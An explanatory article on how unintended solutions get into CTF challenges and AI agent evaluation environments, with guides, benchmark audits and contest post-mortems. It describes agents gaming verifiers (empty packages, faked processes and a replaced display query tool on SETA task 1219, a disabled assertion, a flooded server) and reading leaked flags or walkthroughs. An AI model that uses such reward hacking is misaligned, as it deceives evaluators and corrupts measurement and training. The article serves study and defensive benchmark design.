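# Keeping unintended solutions out of AI agent evaluation environments

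## CTF challenges, agent environments and unintended solutions

Capture the flag (CTF) is a computer security contest in which players break or analyse prepared systems to obtain secret strings, called flags, each of which proves that a player has solved one challenge. Researchers test AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by running commands and reading the results) in much the same way. They prepare a small computer system, state a goal, and use a program to check whether the agent reached it. The person who writes a challenge or test usually has one route to the goal in mind, but players and agents keep finding others.

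An unintended solution earns credit for a task in a way the task's author did not plan. Some unintended solutions are good work. A shortcut is an unintended solution that earns credit without using the skill the author meant to test. When an AI agent takes a shortcut, researchers call it reward hacking, meaning that the agent raises its score or reward without performing the intended task.

### How a CTF works

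According to *What is Capture The Flag?*, an introduction by the contest software maker CTFd, organisers in the most common format publish a set of challenges, and competitors earn points by submitting the flags they recover to a scoring engine. Harder challenges are usually worth more points. A typical online event runs for 24 or 48 hours.

A challenge's author writes its description, picks a category for the main technique and sets the flag. rCTF's *Running a successful CTF*, a guide for organisers, lists the other common parts. Many challenges come with files to download. Some also have a remote service, a deliberately vulnerable program on the organisers' machines that players connect to and attack. Teams may share one copy of the service or each get their own, which rCTF recommends when a solve changes files or other lasting state. The guide also recommends that authors supply a working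 solution. Organisers need it for the playtest, in which someone other than the author tries the challenge before release, and during the event when a player reports that something is broken.

*Capture the Flags* (2026), a study of language models on CTF challenges, takes as its example an easy challenge called *Dynastic*, which has no remote service. Players receive an encrypted message and the program that encrypted it, which shifts each letter according to its position in the text. Anyone who works out how to reverse the shift can read the flag. The scoreboard checks only whether the submitted string matches the stored one, not how the player obtained it.

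### How an agent environment works

An environment is everything an agent gets for a task (the instruction, files, software and permissions) plus a verifier, which is the program or model that decides whether the agent solved the task. Harbor, a framework for running agent tasks, stores each task as a directory with an instruction, a test script, and a recipe for building a container, which is an isolated, disposable computer system running inside a larger one.

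The harness is the software shared across tasks. For each task, it starts a fresh container and gives the agent the instruction. It then passes the agent's commands to the container and returns the results to the agent. The transcript is the record of this exchange. When the agent stops, the harness runs the test script, which checks what the agent left behind and records a numeric score.

Task authors usually include a reference solution, which is a working answer of their own. Harbor has a stand-in agent, the "Oracle", that runs this solution, and Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes this as sanity checking. If the verifier rejects the reference solution, something is wrong with the task. Acceptance shows that the task has a solution and that the verifier accepts one correct answer, but it doesn't show which wrong answers the verifier would also accept.

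In the older format of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, authors sometimes accidentally copied the tests into the container image, according to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*. Harbor keeps the tests in a separate folder and copies them into the container at run time.

| Part | CTF challenge | Agent environment |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Description and category | Instruction |
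| Material | Downloadable files, remote service | Files and software in a container |
| Means | The player's own tools | Tools and permissions that the harness provides |
| Proof of success | The flag | Files, running programs or output left in the container; sometimes a flag |
| Judge | Scoreboard comparing two strings | Verifier |
| Author's own answer | Solution for playtesters and support staff | Reference solution that the harness can run |
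| Result | Points and a rank | Benchmark score or training reward |

Most of the rows match closely, but the proof of success differs, and that difference causes much of the trouble with agent environments. A player cannot forge a flag, only find it or guess it, and guessing rarely works. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched its records of agents attempting CTF challenges, it found frequent guesses and no correct ones. The contest author therefore has to worry mainly about where the flag is and who can reach it. An agent that has to configure a server has no secret to submit, so the verifier must inspect the machine, which the agent has just been controlling.

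Some environment builders use CTF-style flags for this reason. *unix-ctf* (Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks that hide a flag behind a single Unix feature, so that finding the flag requires using that feature. It discards any candidate task in which a plain search of the disk finds the flag.

### One verifier, two uses

A benchmark score is the sum of the verifier's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high reward, the same verdict is the reward. For example, Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes a set-up in which the task's own verifier runs once after each attempt and its score goes directly to the training algorithm.

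CTF challenges, originally written for contests, are now also used to train agents. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, packaged 658 of them in containers for this purpose, with the flag as feedback. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, object that the 486 transcripts used for that training were selected for producing the flag, regardless of how the agent got it. Besides inflating benchmark scores, shortcuts become part of what a model learns to do when it is trained on them.

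### When an unintended solution is fair

Contest organisers can be lenient about unintended solutions. rCTF recommends accepting them unless they involve attacking shared infrastructure or another team, on the grounds that finding a path the author missed is part of solving. Suppose an author writes a cryptography challenge and overlooks a bug in the web page that serves it. A team that gets the flag through the bug has shown real skill at security, which is what the contest exists to reward.

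Evaluators claim to measure a named skill, so a benchmark needs a stricter standard for solutions than the spirit of a CTF contest. If an agent solves a cryptography challenge without using cryptography, counting the solve makes the reported cryptography score wrong. CVE-Bench, for example, asks agents to exploit a particular catalogued vulnerability and cause a certain effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. Some agents caused the effect by flooding the server with data instead. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its evaluators then added a rule to the instructions that an agent fails if it causes the effect without exploiting the vulnerability. The flood would have been a valid solution if they had only wanted to know whether an agent could take the server down.

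CAISI counts a solution as cheating when it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the instructions did not prohibit it and the model could not have known better. This definition is sensible for measurement, though "cheating" is too harsh a word for some of the cases. Loopholes also make comparisons between models unfair, because they penalise models that stick to the task as intended.

Reusing old challenges also changes which web searches count as legitimate. While a contest is running, new challenges have no published walkthroughs, so a player who searches the web finds documentation and general techniques. After the event, competitors post their solutions, and an agent that looks one up shows only that it can use a search engine. CAISI still regards some internet use as legitimate on security tasks, including installing packages and consulting a public database of factored numbers.

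### SETA task 1219

Shen, Rainton and colleagues built SETA, a collection of terminal tasks that reuses Terminal-Bench's harness for both evaluation and training (*SETA*). A language model wrote the tasks from questions and answers collected on the web, and also wrote their tests and reference solutions. The collection has since grown to 1,376 tasks, according to EnvCommons' *SETA*.

Task 1219 concerns a build server that must run browser tests and take screenshots at 1920×1080, 1280×720 and 800×600. The agent has to install and configure a dummy display driver, a program that stands in for a monitor, so that the system's display query tool reports all three sizes. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, describe three ways in which agents, under orders to cheat for an audit, passed without building any display:

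- They installed packages that had the right names and no working contents.
- They ran a dummy process under the display server's name and left marker files that made the startup script appear to have succeeded.
- They replaced the query tool with a substitute that printed the three expected sizes.

Judging by these passes, the verifier relied on the package manager's records, the list of running processes, the marker files and the query tool's printed output. These are all indirect evidence about a display, and an agent with administrator rights can produce any of them itself. The agent needs those rights to install a driver.

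The verifier should have checked that a browser on this machine can draw a page at each of the three sizes. A more direct test would open a known page, capture it at each size and examine the images, using tools from outside the container that the agent could not have replaced. A smaller fix, such as checking that the query tool is genuine, would leave the other unintended solutions open, as Zhong and colleagues point out.

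The reference solutions that Shen and colleagues used to validate their tasks would not have exposed any of this, because a real display passes the tests just as a fake one does. Their training reward is the share of tests passed, plus a bonus for passing all of them. If one test checks only the package list, an agent can earn some reward with empty packages even when the rest of the deception fails.

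Some unintended solutions to the same task would be harmless. Suppose an agent had used a different virtual display program, and the browser tests ran properly at all three sizes. A strict reader might mark the attempt down because the instruction names a type of driver, but the build server would work and the agent would have shown that it can set up a virtual display. A verifier that required the author's exact packages would reject this agent and accept the one with the empty packages.

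### Solution contamination and grader gaming

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, divide cheating in evaluations into two types. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automated scoring to score well without doing the task as intended.

Contamination often comes through the internet, as with the walkthroughs, but it can also happen offline. CAISI found that the flag for one challenge in Cybench, a benchmark made from past CTF challenges, was in a configuration file that agents could open. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix old bugs in open-source software, the version history inside the container could reveal the developers' later fix. Unlike training-data contamination, in which a model is exposed to the benchmark's answers before the evaluation starts, this contamination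 happens during the run, so it can affect a benchmark newer than the model.

All three passes on task 1219 are grader gaming, and so is the flooded server. Another example comes from SWE-bench Verified, where a model had to fix a bug that made an assertion (a built-in check) fail, but disabled the assertion instead. A single run can also combine contamination with grader gaming, as when an agent reads the expected values in a misplaced test file and then writes a program that prints them.

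Separating contamination from grader gaming is useful because they come from different design errors. In contamination, the author left the answer within the agent's reach, and the remedy is to remove it or block access to it. Grader gaming is possible even when the agent can't reach any secrets, because the check accepts evidence that the agent can produce without doing the work.

### Four rates with four denominators

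"How many tasks leak?" has several answers, and published figures are easy to confuse. Researchers use at least four rates:

- **Hackable tasks among all tasks.** A task is hackable if at least one attempt has earned full credit through a shortcut.
- **Successful attacks among attempts,** or the attack success rate. The attempts are deliberate: someone has told the agent to cheat the verifier.
- **Unearned passes among passes.** An unearned pass is a run the verifier accepted although the agent did not properly do the intended task.
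- **Cheating runs among all runs.** These are ordinary runs, including failures, and the rate here counts those in which cheating earned the credit.

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 tasks. A team tells an agent to cheat and gives it three attempts at each task, 300 in all. It succeeds in 36 attempts, across 20 different tasks. The team then runs an ordinary evaluation, with five runs per task and no encouragement to cheat. Of these 500 runs, 200 pass. Reviewers read the 200 transcripts and reject 20. The agent took a shortcut in 10 of the rejected runs. In the other 10, it worked honestly but made an error that the tests didn't catch.

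| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable tasks among all tasks | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Successful attacks among attempts | 36 of 300 | 12% |
| Unearned passes among passes | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| Cheating runs among all runs | 10 of 500 | 2% |

A fifth of this benchmark can accurately be called hackable, even though agents cheated in only one run out of fifty.

The measured share of hackable tasks is a minimum, because further attempts can only raise it. It can also be well above the attack success rate. When Zhong and colleagues ran three attacks on each of 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, 39.2% of the attacks passed the verifier, but 55.8% of the tasks let at least one through. Their larger audit found 323 hackable tasks among 1,968, or 16%. The total number of tasks has to be counted carefully because the benchmarks overlap. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026),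 which describes the audit's dataset, reports 331 hackable tasks among 1,860, or nearly 18%.

The audit also reports that 4,848 runs passed the verifier and that a language model acting as judge classed 75% of them as hacks. The agents had instructions to cheat, so this figure cannot be used to estimate the share of unearned passes in normal use.

Reported rates vary most on Cybench. Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench runs. Milner and colleagues tested six newer models on the same benchmark and found that 38% of recovered flags had no demonstrated exploit behind them. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of all runs and the second is a share of recovered flags. Milner and colleagues' agents recovered a flag in about 36% of runs, so flags without a demonstrated exploit occurred in roughly 14% of all runs.

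The rest of the difference comes from the models and set-ups used, and from what each team counted. CAISI counted flags and walkthroughs found online, in cases that a human reviewer confirmed. Milner and colleagues set aside every flag without a visible exploit, including those an agent had worked out in its reasoning. An agent that deciphered *Dynastic* in its reasoning, without running any commands, would be counted in the 38% even though it had solved the challenge as intended.

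## How CTF organisers design and playtest challenges

CTF organisers learn to prevent shortcuts mostly from one another. People who have run contests publish guides to the mistakes they keep seeing, and three of these guides cover unintended solutions in some detail. The security company OtterSec publishes the 2026 rCTF guide, which includes a long list of common mistakes. rCTF's *Meta* page presents the advice as lessons from contests the team has run. The older *Suggestions for running a CTF* describes itself as an attempt to summarise opinions in the CTF community. It is part of pwning's public repository *Tips, Tricks, and Suggestions for Running a CTF* (2014), which was last changed in August 2022. The third guide is a short article for new authors by Venax (2025) on the website of picoCTF, a contest aimed at school students.

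The three guides base their advice on experience, and none describes a trial, such as releasing a challenge with and without some precaution and counting the shortcuts. This matters little for the design rules, because a reader can usually see how a leak arises and why the rule would close it. The advice about testing is harder to judge, because its value depends on how many shortcuts testers find, and the guides give no figures.

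### Second routes to the flag

A challenge author intends players to get the flag by exploiting one weakness, but the flag is stored in a file, a database or memory, and players may find another way to read it. CAISI found a Cybench flag exposed this way in a readable configuration file.

For challenges in which players log in to a prepared machine, *Suggestions for running a CTF* recommends checking that players can read the flag only through the intended solution and that only the administrator can change it. Challenge authors should also run the reference solution from an ordinary player's account, because with administrator rights they can read everything and won't notice a wrong permission.

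TU Graz's *SEAD KU Intro* (2023), slides for a university course in which students write challenges, tells students to design an application that is secure apart from the chosen flaw. It warns them about exposed internal databases and memory errors, and tells them to package only the files that players need. TU Graz accepts unintended exploits that are more complex than the planned one.

Players often download a copy of the program they will attack, so the author has to keep the real flag out of that copy. TU Graz has students store the flag in a separate file. rCTF discourages using separate code files for this, because players who see a reference to a missing file wonder what else that file does. It prefers a program that reads the flag from the server's settings and otherwise uses an obviously fake one. This also lets players run the program unchanged at home. If the flag has to be inside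 the program, TU Graz asks for separate versions for the server and for download.

Flags can also leak before a challenge opens. Players may fetch files early if the file names are predictable, so *Suggestions for running a CTF* recommends adding a long hash of the contents to each name. rCTF gives a similar warning about services that organisers start in advance under guessable names.

When a contest runs on rented cloud machines, a challenge container can often reach the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a machine can collect temporary credentials for the cloud account. A player who controls the container may then get into systems far outside the challenge. rCTF tells organisers to block the address and to check the block from inside a container, since the block silently fails in some network set-ups. It also tells them to assume that players can run code in every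 container, even where the intended solution doesn't require it.

Players can guess a badly chosen flag. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, notes that many contests use jokes or phrases as flags, and that a player who recovers half of one can often infer the rest. Organisers can avoid this by using a random string as the flag.

### Changes that one player leaves behind

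When all teams connect to one long-running service, the first player to break in can replace the program, leave a back door or stop the service. Later players then face a different challenge, which may be trivial or impossible. Under rCTF's rule, each connection gets its own sandbox, a restricted space from which a process cannot affect the rest of the machine. The sandbox has read-only files, no network access, and limits on time and memory.

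Players can leave shortcuts for others without breaking into the server. In an example from TU Graz, a player registers an account with a trivial password and then uses the intended flaw to make it an administrator account. Other players can then skip the flaw by guessing the password. TU Graz suggests generating the passwords or clearing accounts regularly, and ideally having no logins or stored state.

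When several teams log in to the same machine, a team's working files can give away its solution. *Suggestions for running a CTF* recommends separate accounts, temporary folders whose contents other teams cannot list, and a setting that hides each team's running processes from the others. For challenges that attack the operating system's kernel, each team should get its own virtual machine, because a failed attempt usually crashes the machine. Players may also expose their exploits to other players in blockchain challenges, and Zellic's *How to create an Ethereum CTF challenge* calls this a common problem.

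Isolation isn't always practical. *What I've Learned Writing CTF Challenges* (Genovese, 2017) draws on experience of organising the DEF CON CTF, one of the best-known contests. It recommends a separate process for each connection but gives two cases where that is difficult: programs that start slowly, and web challenges whose intended solution involves planting something in a shared database. Giving each team a private copy of the challenge solves the second problem but requires running many more copies.

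### Parameters within reach of standard tools

In cryptography challenges, players often have to exploit a mistake in how someone used a cipher. If the author picks small numbers to keep the challenge readable or quick to run, players can ignore the mistake and break the cipher by computation.

rCTF warns that free software can factor a 512-bit RSA modulus, the public number on which that cipher's security depends, in minutes on a workstation. Minutes is too optimistic, but a team with enough rented machines can do it during a weekend contest, so the warning is sound. The guide's other example is wrong as written. It concerns the discrete logarithm problem, which means recovering a secret exponent from the result of repeated multiplication in a mathematical group, and it states that a 256-bit problem in a generic group falls to a method called Pollard's rho. That method takes roughly the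 square root of the group's size in steps. For a group whose size is a 256-bit prime, this is about 2^128 steps, far beyond any computer. The danger is real when the group's size is a product of small primes, because a player can solve a small problem for each prime and combine the answers. An author who took the guide literally would reject some safe parameters, which does no harm.

Players can also bypass the intended solution by guessing a secret over the network. rCTF treats a secret of 24 bits or fewer as weak enough to try exhaustively. A player who makes 100 attempts per second would try all of the at most 16.8 million values in about 47 hours, and so has a slightly better than even chance of finding the secret within a 24-hour contest. A limit of one attempt per second reduces that chance to about 0.5%.

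Besides rate limits, rCTF suggests a larger secret, or proof of work, which requires the player to complete a small computation for each connection. At onsite events, many teams may share one network address, so a rate limit per address can block honest players. rCTF therefore recommends relaxing the limit for the venue, which also makes guessing easier for anyone there.

When challenge authors want small numbers for teaching, rCTF advises making the flag depend on understanding the problem's structure, so that computing the raw secret is not enough.

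The guides also disagree about how much computation an intended solution may require. Chellappan's *Capture The Flag Creation Guidelines*, written for the training platform FifthDomain, limits guessing tasks to five minutes. *Suggestions for running a CTF* allows up to an hour of local computation on ordinary hardware for cryptography. Both limits are judgements about what is fair to players with slow computers.

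### Checks that reveal partial progress

In a reverse-engineering challenge, players receive a program that accepts or rejects a flag, and they must work out from its code which flag it accepts. The simplest check compares the input with the flag one character at a time and stops at the first difference. The program then runs slightly longer when the first character of a guess is correct, and a player who measures this can recover the flag without understanding the program.

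A flag with 16 random hexadecimal characters has 16^16 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19, but a player who can confirm each character separately needs at most 16 × 16 = 256 guesses. Rate limits don't help, because the program runs on the player's own machine, where the player can count its instructions exactly. rCTF's remedy is for the program to process the whole input before reporting a result, so that it does the same amount of work however much of the guess is right.

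Some solutions depend on knowing that every flag starts with the contest's name or has a fixed length, and rCTF recommends that challenge authors state such facts in the source code. If only some challenges contain the statement, players learn which ones depend on it, so rCTF recommends including it in every cryptography and reverse-engineering challenge.

The opposite fault is a check that accepts too many answers. If several inputs satisfy a program's conditions but the scoreboard accepts only the author's, it rejects players who found one of the others. *Suggestions for running a CTF* calls this by far the most common mistake that breaks reverse-engineering challenges. It recommends that authors who cannot narrow the check to one answer provide a separate form that takes any valid input and returns a fixed flag. The form also keeps the flag out of the program that players download.

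### Software that changes after testing

An author tests a challenge with specific versions of the operating system and its libraries. If the container recipe names only a general release of the operating system, rebuilding the container a month later can change the library versions. rCTF requires authors to pin the base image by its digest, a fingerprint that identifies one exact version, and not to run upgrades inside the container.

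Differences between the test machine and the contest machine usually break the intended exploit, but they can also make a challenge easier. *Suggestions for running a CTF* recounts that the organisers of the first pCTF discovered only afterwards that their production machine didn't support a memory protection. It tells organisers to run every full solution on the final machines and confirm that the expected protections work there.

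Pinning versions is compatible with TU Graz's advice to keep them up to date, because the two rules can apply to different parts of the system. The libraries the exploit depends on should stay fixed. Old software elsewhere is a risk because a newly published vulnerability in it may open another route to the flag. rCTF pins what is inside the container, keeps the host machine patched, and restarts it into the updated system before the event.

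### From working solution to release

rCTF's suggested schedule has authors start writing two months before a contest. Two weeks before, the organisers stop accepting new ideas and concentrate on playtests and revisions, and one week before, they finalise every challenge. Confirmed bug fixes can still go in after that. The freeze protects the results of testing, since a playtest of Monday's version may no longer hold after a substantial change on Tuesday. It also makes repairs cheaper. Genovese describes a colleague who found a bug in about 30 seconds during late testing. The fix took 30 minutes, and Genovese estimated that it would have taken five a week earlier.

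Before the contest opens, the routine has several parts:

- **A runnable reference solution.** Genovese wants a single command that prints the flag. *Suggestions for running a CTF* warns that a script which merely takes control of the vulnerable program may not be enough, and recommends that someone other than the author write the solution, to show that players can find it without reading the author's mind.
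- **Two playtesters per challenge.** rCTF has authors test one another's work and calls two testers "the safer bet", without saying how much safer. TU Graz asks for someone to try the challenge alone, which shows how hard it is and whether it depends on guessing.
- **A check of the packaged files.** Authors sometimes change the source and forget to rebuild the archive that players download. rCTF recommends producing the download, the running service and the settings from the same revision of the code.
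- **A dry run.** Organisers test registration, starting a service, flag submission and scoring on the systems they will use in the contest.
- **A named owner.** Each challenge has someone responsible for responding first when it breaks.

Each challenge's owner matters when teams find a shortcut, because changing the challenge during the contest can undo the progress of teams already working on it. Someone has to decide quickly whether to leave the challenge alone, repair it or release a revenge challenge, which is a fixed version published separately.

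Most of these checks concern whether a challenge works. rCTF's pre-event checklist includes playtesting the challenge, but not looking for a way round it. FifthDomain's review, as Chellappan describes it, covers the walkthrough, the files and the wording, but has no step for unintended solutions. Venax explicitly asks authors to rule them out during testing. Authors may believe that their challenge requires ten steps when a ten-line script can solve it. Venax expects several rounds of testing and recommends testers with CTF experience.

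### What a playtest can miss

Only a few testers try a challenge before hundreds of teams do, so contestants will find things the testers missed simply because there are more contestants. The table gives the results for two testers and 300 teams, assuming each tester and each team has the same independent chance of noticing a certain shortcut.

| Chance that one tester or team notices the shortcut | Both testers miss it | At least one team finds it |
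|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 81% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 26% |

Two testers will probably catch an obvious shortcut, but about half the time they will both miss one that 30% of people would notice. The organisers would need about 300 testers for a 95% chance of catching a shortcut that only 1% of people would notice.

Real testers may do worse than this. Authors who test one another's challenges have often discussed them and may share the same assumptions. A tester who reaches the flag by the intended route has little reason to look for others, whereas contestants racing for points will take any route the rules allow. A tester working alone never encounters anything another player has left behind, so leaks through shared state may stay hidden until several people use the service at once.

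Organisers can, however, raise the chance of noticing a shortcut. A third ordinary tester would increase the chance of catching the 1% shortcut only from 2% to 3%, but a tester who is given the source code and told to get the flag without using the intended technique might have a far better chance. If organisers have time for only one more playtest, it should probably be of this second kind, although none of the guides has compared the two.

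A reference solution shows only that a challenge is solvable, not that it is free of shortcuts. The automated check in *Guidelines for Challenge Validation*, a set of instructions for students, has the same limit. It runs a solver program in a container and gives the challenge a verification badge if the program retrieves the flag. To look for shortcuts, an author needs tests that should fail, such as the plain disk search that the *unix-ctf* generator runs on its tasks. Each such test covers only a shortcut that someone has already thought of.

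### What education researchers have measured

Researchers who study CTFs in teaching have measured cheating and student performance more closely than the quality of testing. Janse van Rensburg and Baker examined 22 contests in depth and analysed records of 879, but their research questions covered matters such as entry rules, formats, scoring and prizes, not how organisers tested their challenges. Organisers had officially released the challenges for 28% of the contests examined in depth and solutions for 23%. The lack of official releases for most contests makes it harder for outsiders to check the designs later, though players' own walkthroughs were often plentiful.

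Burket, Chapman and colleagues, in *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, measured flag sharing at picoCTF in 2014. They generated different versions of some challenges so that they could detect copied flags. About 0.8% of the flags submitted for these challenges were copies, and 14% of teams submitted at least one. Flags can leak between players in this way even when a challenge is perfectly designed.

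*Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) comes closest to measuring challenge quality. It compared CTF scores with exam marks for 37 students who completed two sets of challenges as homework in a security course in Singapore. If flags reflect skill, students who collect more of them should also do better in the exam. The correlation was only 0.31, or 0.49 with optional bonus challenges included. The researchers attribute these modest figures partly to free hints and a scoring ceiling, since at least half the students had full marks without the bonuses. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the challenges were sound.

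Vykopal and colleagues also recommend having teaching assistants try challenges and hints beforehand, but they didn't compare tested challenges with untested ones. Their analysis of the contest's logs is more useful for finding shortcuts. They estimated the shortest time in which an expert could solve certain challenges and looked for students who had been faster. On one challenge with a minimum of 75 seconds, they found seven solves that took between 9 and 53 seconds. They also found 11 cases in which six students submitted the correct flag without first downloading a file needed to find it.

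An organiser can run both checks with little effort after release, when hundreds of players will have tried more approaches than two testers could. A suspicious solve still needs investigation, because exploiting a flaw in the challenge and submitting a friend's flag can look the same in the logs. When the instructors questioned students about suspicious solves in the second assignment, three admitted to using shared flags, while others said they had worked out the approach in a group and then solved the challenges on their own.

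## Organisers' post-mortems of past competitions

After a contest, some organisers and challenge authors publish post-mortems of what went wrong. These show that experienced people under time pressure still make mistakes that the guides warn against. They also record what organisers did after players found unintended solutions.

### The DEF CON finals of 2020

Order of the Overflow's *DC 28 CTF Postmortem*, one of the most detailed accounts, covers the 2020 DEF CON CTF finals. The main problem was inadequate testing rather than a leaked answer. Teams broke into a service, but the flags they got earned no points.

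The finals used the attack-defence format, in which each team defends its own copy of a set of vulnerable services and attacks the other teams' copies. The organisers plant new flags every round, and stale flags, those left over from earlier rounds, earn no points.

Order of the Overflow, the group that ran the finals, had written a service called *bdooos* for special hardware that every team would have. When the pandemic moved the contest online, the group set up the hardware in an academic office instead. Two days before the start, COVID restrictions closed the office to them, so they hurriedly ported the service to an emulator, which is software that imitates other hardware. The port made some extra vulnerabilities unusable.

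The organisers normally test each team's repairs before installing them, but this didn't work with *bdooos*. For this service alone, they went back to checking during play whether each team's copy still worked, and published the flags of any team that failed. These flags could stay on display after they had expired. When teams complained about this during the third shift, the organisers investigated and concluded that the service was working as designed.

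Just before the fourth and last shift, the service's author was considering whether to restore one of the broken vulnerabilities, and merged in the latest version of the group's challenge template. The merge mistakenly changed the service's isolation setting from shared to private, and the person who deployed it didn't notice. From then on, the system that planted new flags put them in the wrong instances, so teams that broke in found only old flags.

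Nobody retested the flags, because they had worked in the previous shift. After several hours, a leading team reported the problem, but the organisers mistook it for the behaviour they had already investigated. About an hour later, the eventual winner sent a similar report, and the organisers replied with an announcement explaining the published flags. Eleven minutes later, the same team wrote that its attacks were succeeding without producing valid flags, and the organisers finally looked for a bug.

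The organisers already had a program to catch this. At the 2018 finals, a team had successfully attacked a service for about 45 minutes but received only flags full of zeroes, so the organisers added a stale-flag checker the following year. In 2020 they mistakenly believed the checker was running for every service.

Running the reference solution against the live service after the merge, and submitting the flag it returned, would have exposed the fault before the shift began. The checker also needed testing, for example by planting a stale flag to see whether anyone got an alert. Order of the Overflow declines to guess how the final ranking would have changed, though the margin of victory was narrow. A benchmark with the same fault would record capable agents as failures, and an agent usually has no one to report the fault to.

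Late work also caused trouble at smileyCTF. According to .;,;.'s *smileyCTF 2025 Infrastructure Postmortem* (2025), the organisers wrote their contest software from scratch but put off the work until two weeks before the event, and the system went down repeatedly during play.

### Challenges that players solved another way

In other contests, by contrast, players got flags too easily. In *amateursCTF 2023 Blogpost* (2023), flocto, who wrote 13 challenges, describes one that players beat by retrying until they got lucky. It used the CHSH game, a thought experiment from quantum physics in which two partners who can't communicate try to give matching or differing answers as the rules require. They can win at most 75% of rounds without quantum effects, and about 85% with them.

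A bug in flocto's version made 87.5% possible. flocto left it in and raised the pass mark from 84% to 87.5%, hoping that players would have to find and use the bug. As far as flocto could tell, nearly all the solvers used the standard 85% strategy and replayed the game until they did unusually well.

The pass mark was a poor defence against the standard strategy. In a hypothetical game of 1,000 rounds, a player using that strategy would reach 87.5% about 3% of the time, so a few dozen replays would probably be enough to pass. A player who had found the bug would pass only about half the time, because the bug-based strategy averages 87.5%. flocto later wished the mark had been 88% or 88.5%, but that would have made the intended solution depend on luck as well. A longer game with a lower mark would work better. Over 10,000 rounds with a mark of 86.5%, the standard strategy would pass less than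 once in 1,000 games and the bug-based strategy more than 99% of the time.

One player later won every round by carrying information from one round to the next. flocto hadn't planned this either, but called it "a really cool solution". Unlike replaying the game, which took only patience, it required more understanding of the system than the intended route did.

flocto's team had no time for a test run of every challenge, and many of flocto's went out with only the author's own script to prove that they were solvable. flocto believes that testers would have caught the replaying. They might have, but a tester can try the right shortcut and still dismiss it. This happened before Cyber Apocalypse 2021, a contest with 4,740 teams. For one number-theory challenge, *Wii Phit*, a playtester gave the equations to a general-purpose solver, and the program hung. The author had already assumed that the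 numbers were too large for this approach. During the contest, several players made it work by adding one condition that the testers had left out, as CryptoHack's *Cyber Apocalypse 2021* (2021) explains. The failed test had shown only that one way of setting up the solver didn't work.

More recent accounts contain other causes. At SDCTF 2024, players found easier routes through two of the three web challenges written by sheeptester, who admits that the organisers did not playtest:

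- **A pattern instead of the principle.** *utf-wait* used a non-standard version of a common text encoding, and sheeptester wanted players to work out how it represents characters. Some teams noticed repeating patterns in the data and got the flag without learning how the encoding works.
- **A text search instead of analysis.** *open-source* hid its flag in a web page's code. The author disguised the contest's flag prefix but forgot that nearby messages contained the word "flag", so players could find the relevant code by searching for it. The challenge had 106 solves.

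The author had never retrieved the flag from *open-source*, and had only typed the correct flag into the page to confirm that the page accepted it. A plain text search, like the one *unix-ctf* runs on its generated tasks, would have found the weakness in seconds.

The rules also conflicted with the intended solution to *utf-wait*, which required players to try between 81 and 256 possible encodings of one word, even though the contest banned brute-force tools. sheeptester had worried about this before the event, but a colleague thought it was obvious that the challenge was an exception. Other organisers then reprimanded players for attempting the intended solution. sheeptester published a clarification about four hours before the end, and only seven teams solved the challenge. Teams that followed the written rule were at a disadvantage, much as a model that avoids loopholes is on a benchmark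 that contains them.

Some unplanned routes are acceptable. At WPCTF in 2025, players had to investigate an infected computer and find how the malicious program kept itself running. Zeni (2025, *Infection Chain*) expected them to inspect the running processes, but some looked in the standard folder for programs that start automatically and found the only suspicious file there. Zeni was disappointed with this part of the challenge but considered the players' reasoning sound. They knew where to look for such programs, which is a large part of what an investigator needs to know. If Zeni had specifically wanted to test the analysis of running processes, the file in the startup folder would have been a flaw because it let players bypass that analysis.

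A write-up of a PwnSec CTF 2024 challenge by l0mb4rd describes an unintended solution that exploited how a third-party software library handled very large numbers. Players were supposed to estimate an integral, the area under a curve, from three values and use the rounded result as a decryption key. Even the intended route required less precision than the challenge's author claimed to be testing, because the key had only two decimal places and the write-up suggests trying the possible endings if the estimate is slightly off.

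Some of the unintended solutions that players describe are clearly harder than a shortcut. No team solved the hardest cryptography challenge of UMassCTF 2025 during the contest, but sylvie solved it a few hours later. The task was to rig a game of encrypted poker. sylvie's solution differed from the author's and used a mathematical relationship that survives encryption to recognise cards after the shuffle. Finding it tested cryptographic skill as well as any reference solution could.

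### Attacks on scoring and on other teams

Players can also gain an advantage without solving a challenge. In a 2022 blog post, Gynvael Coldwind, who had played CTFs for close to 20 years, collected stories of such abuse. Coldwind tells them from memory, some at second hand, and deliberately does not name the events or people involved. The stories are good evidence of the kinds of abuse organisers should expect, but not of how common they are.

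Several stories involve sabotage. Where organisers had set the wrong file permissions, players who found the flag deleted it or replaced it with a fake so that later teams would submit a wrong answer. In challenges that hid a flag on an invented person's social media page, players reported the page as spam until the platform removed it. Coldwind recommends avoiding tasks that depend on services the organisers don't control. If an organiser's reference solution stops before reading the flag, the organiser may not notice that the flag is missing.

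Other players attacked the scoreboard. One scoring system checked whether a team had already submitted a flag, awarded the points, and only then recorded the submission, so a team could score more than once by submitting the same flag several times at once. In earlier years, organisers often regarded attacks on the scoreboard as part of the game. They took away the false points but gave the team a bonus for finding the vulnerability.

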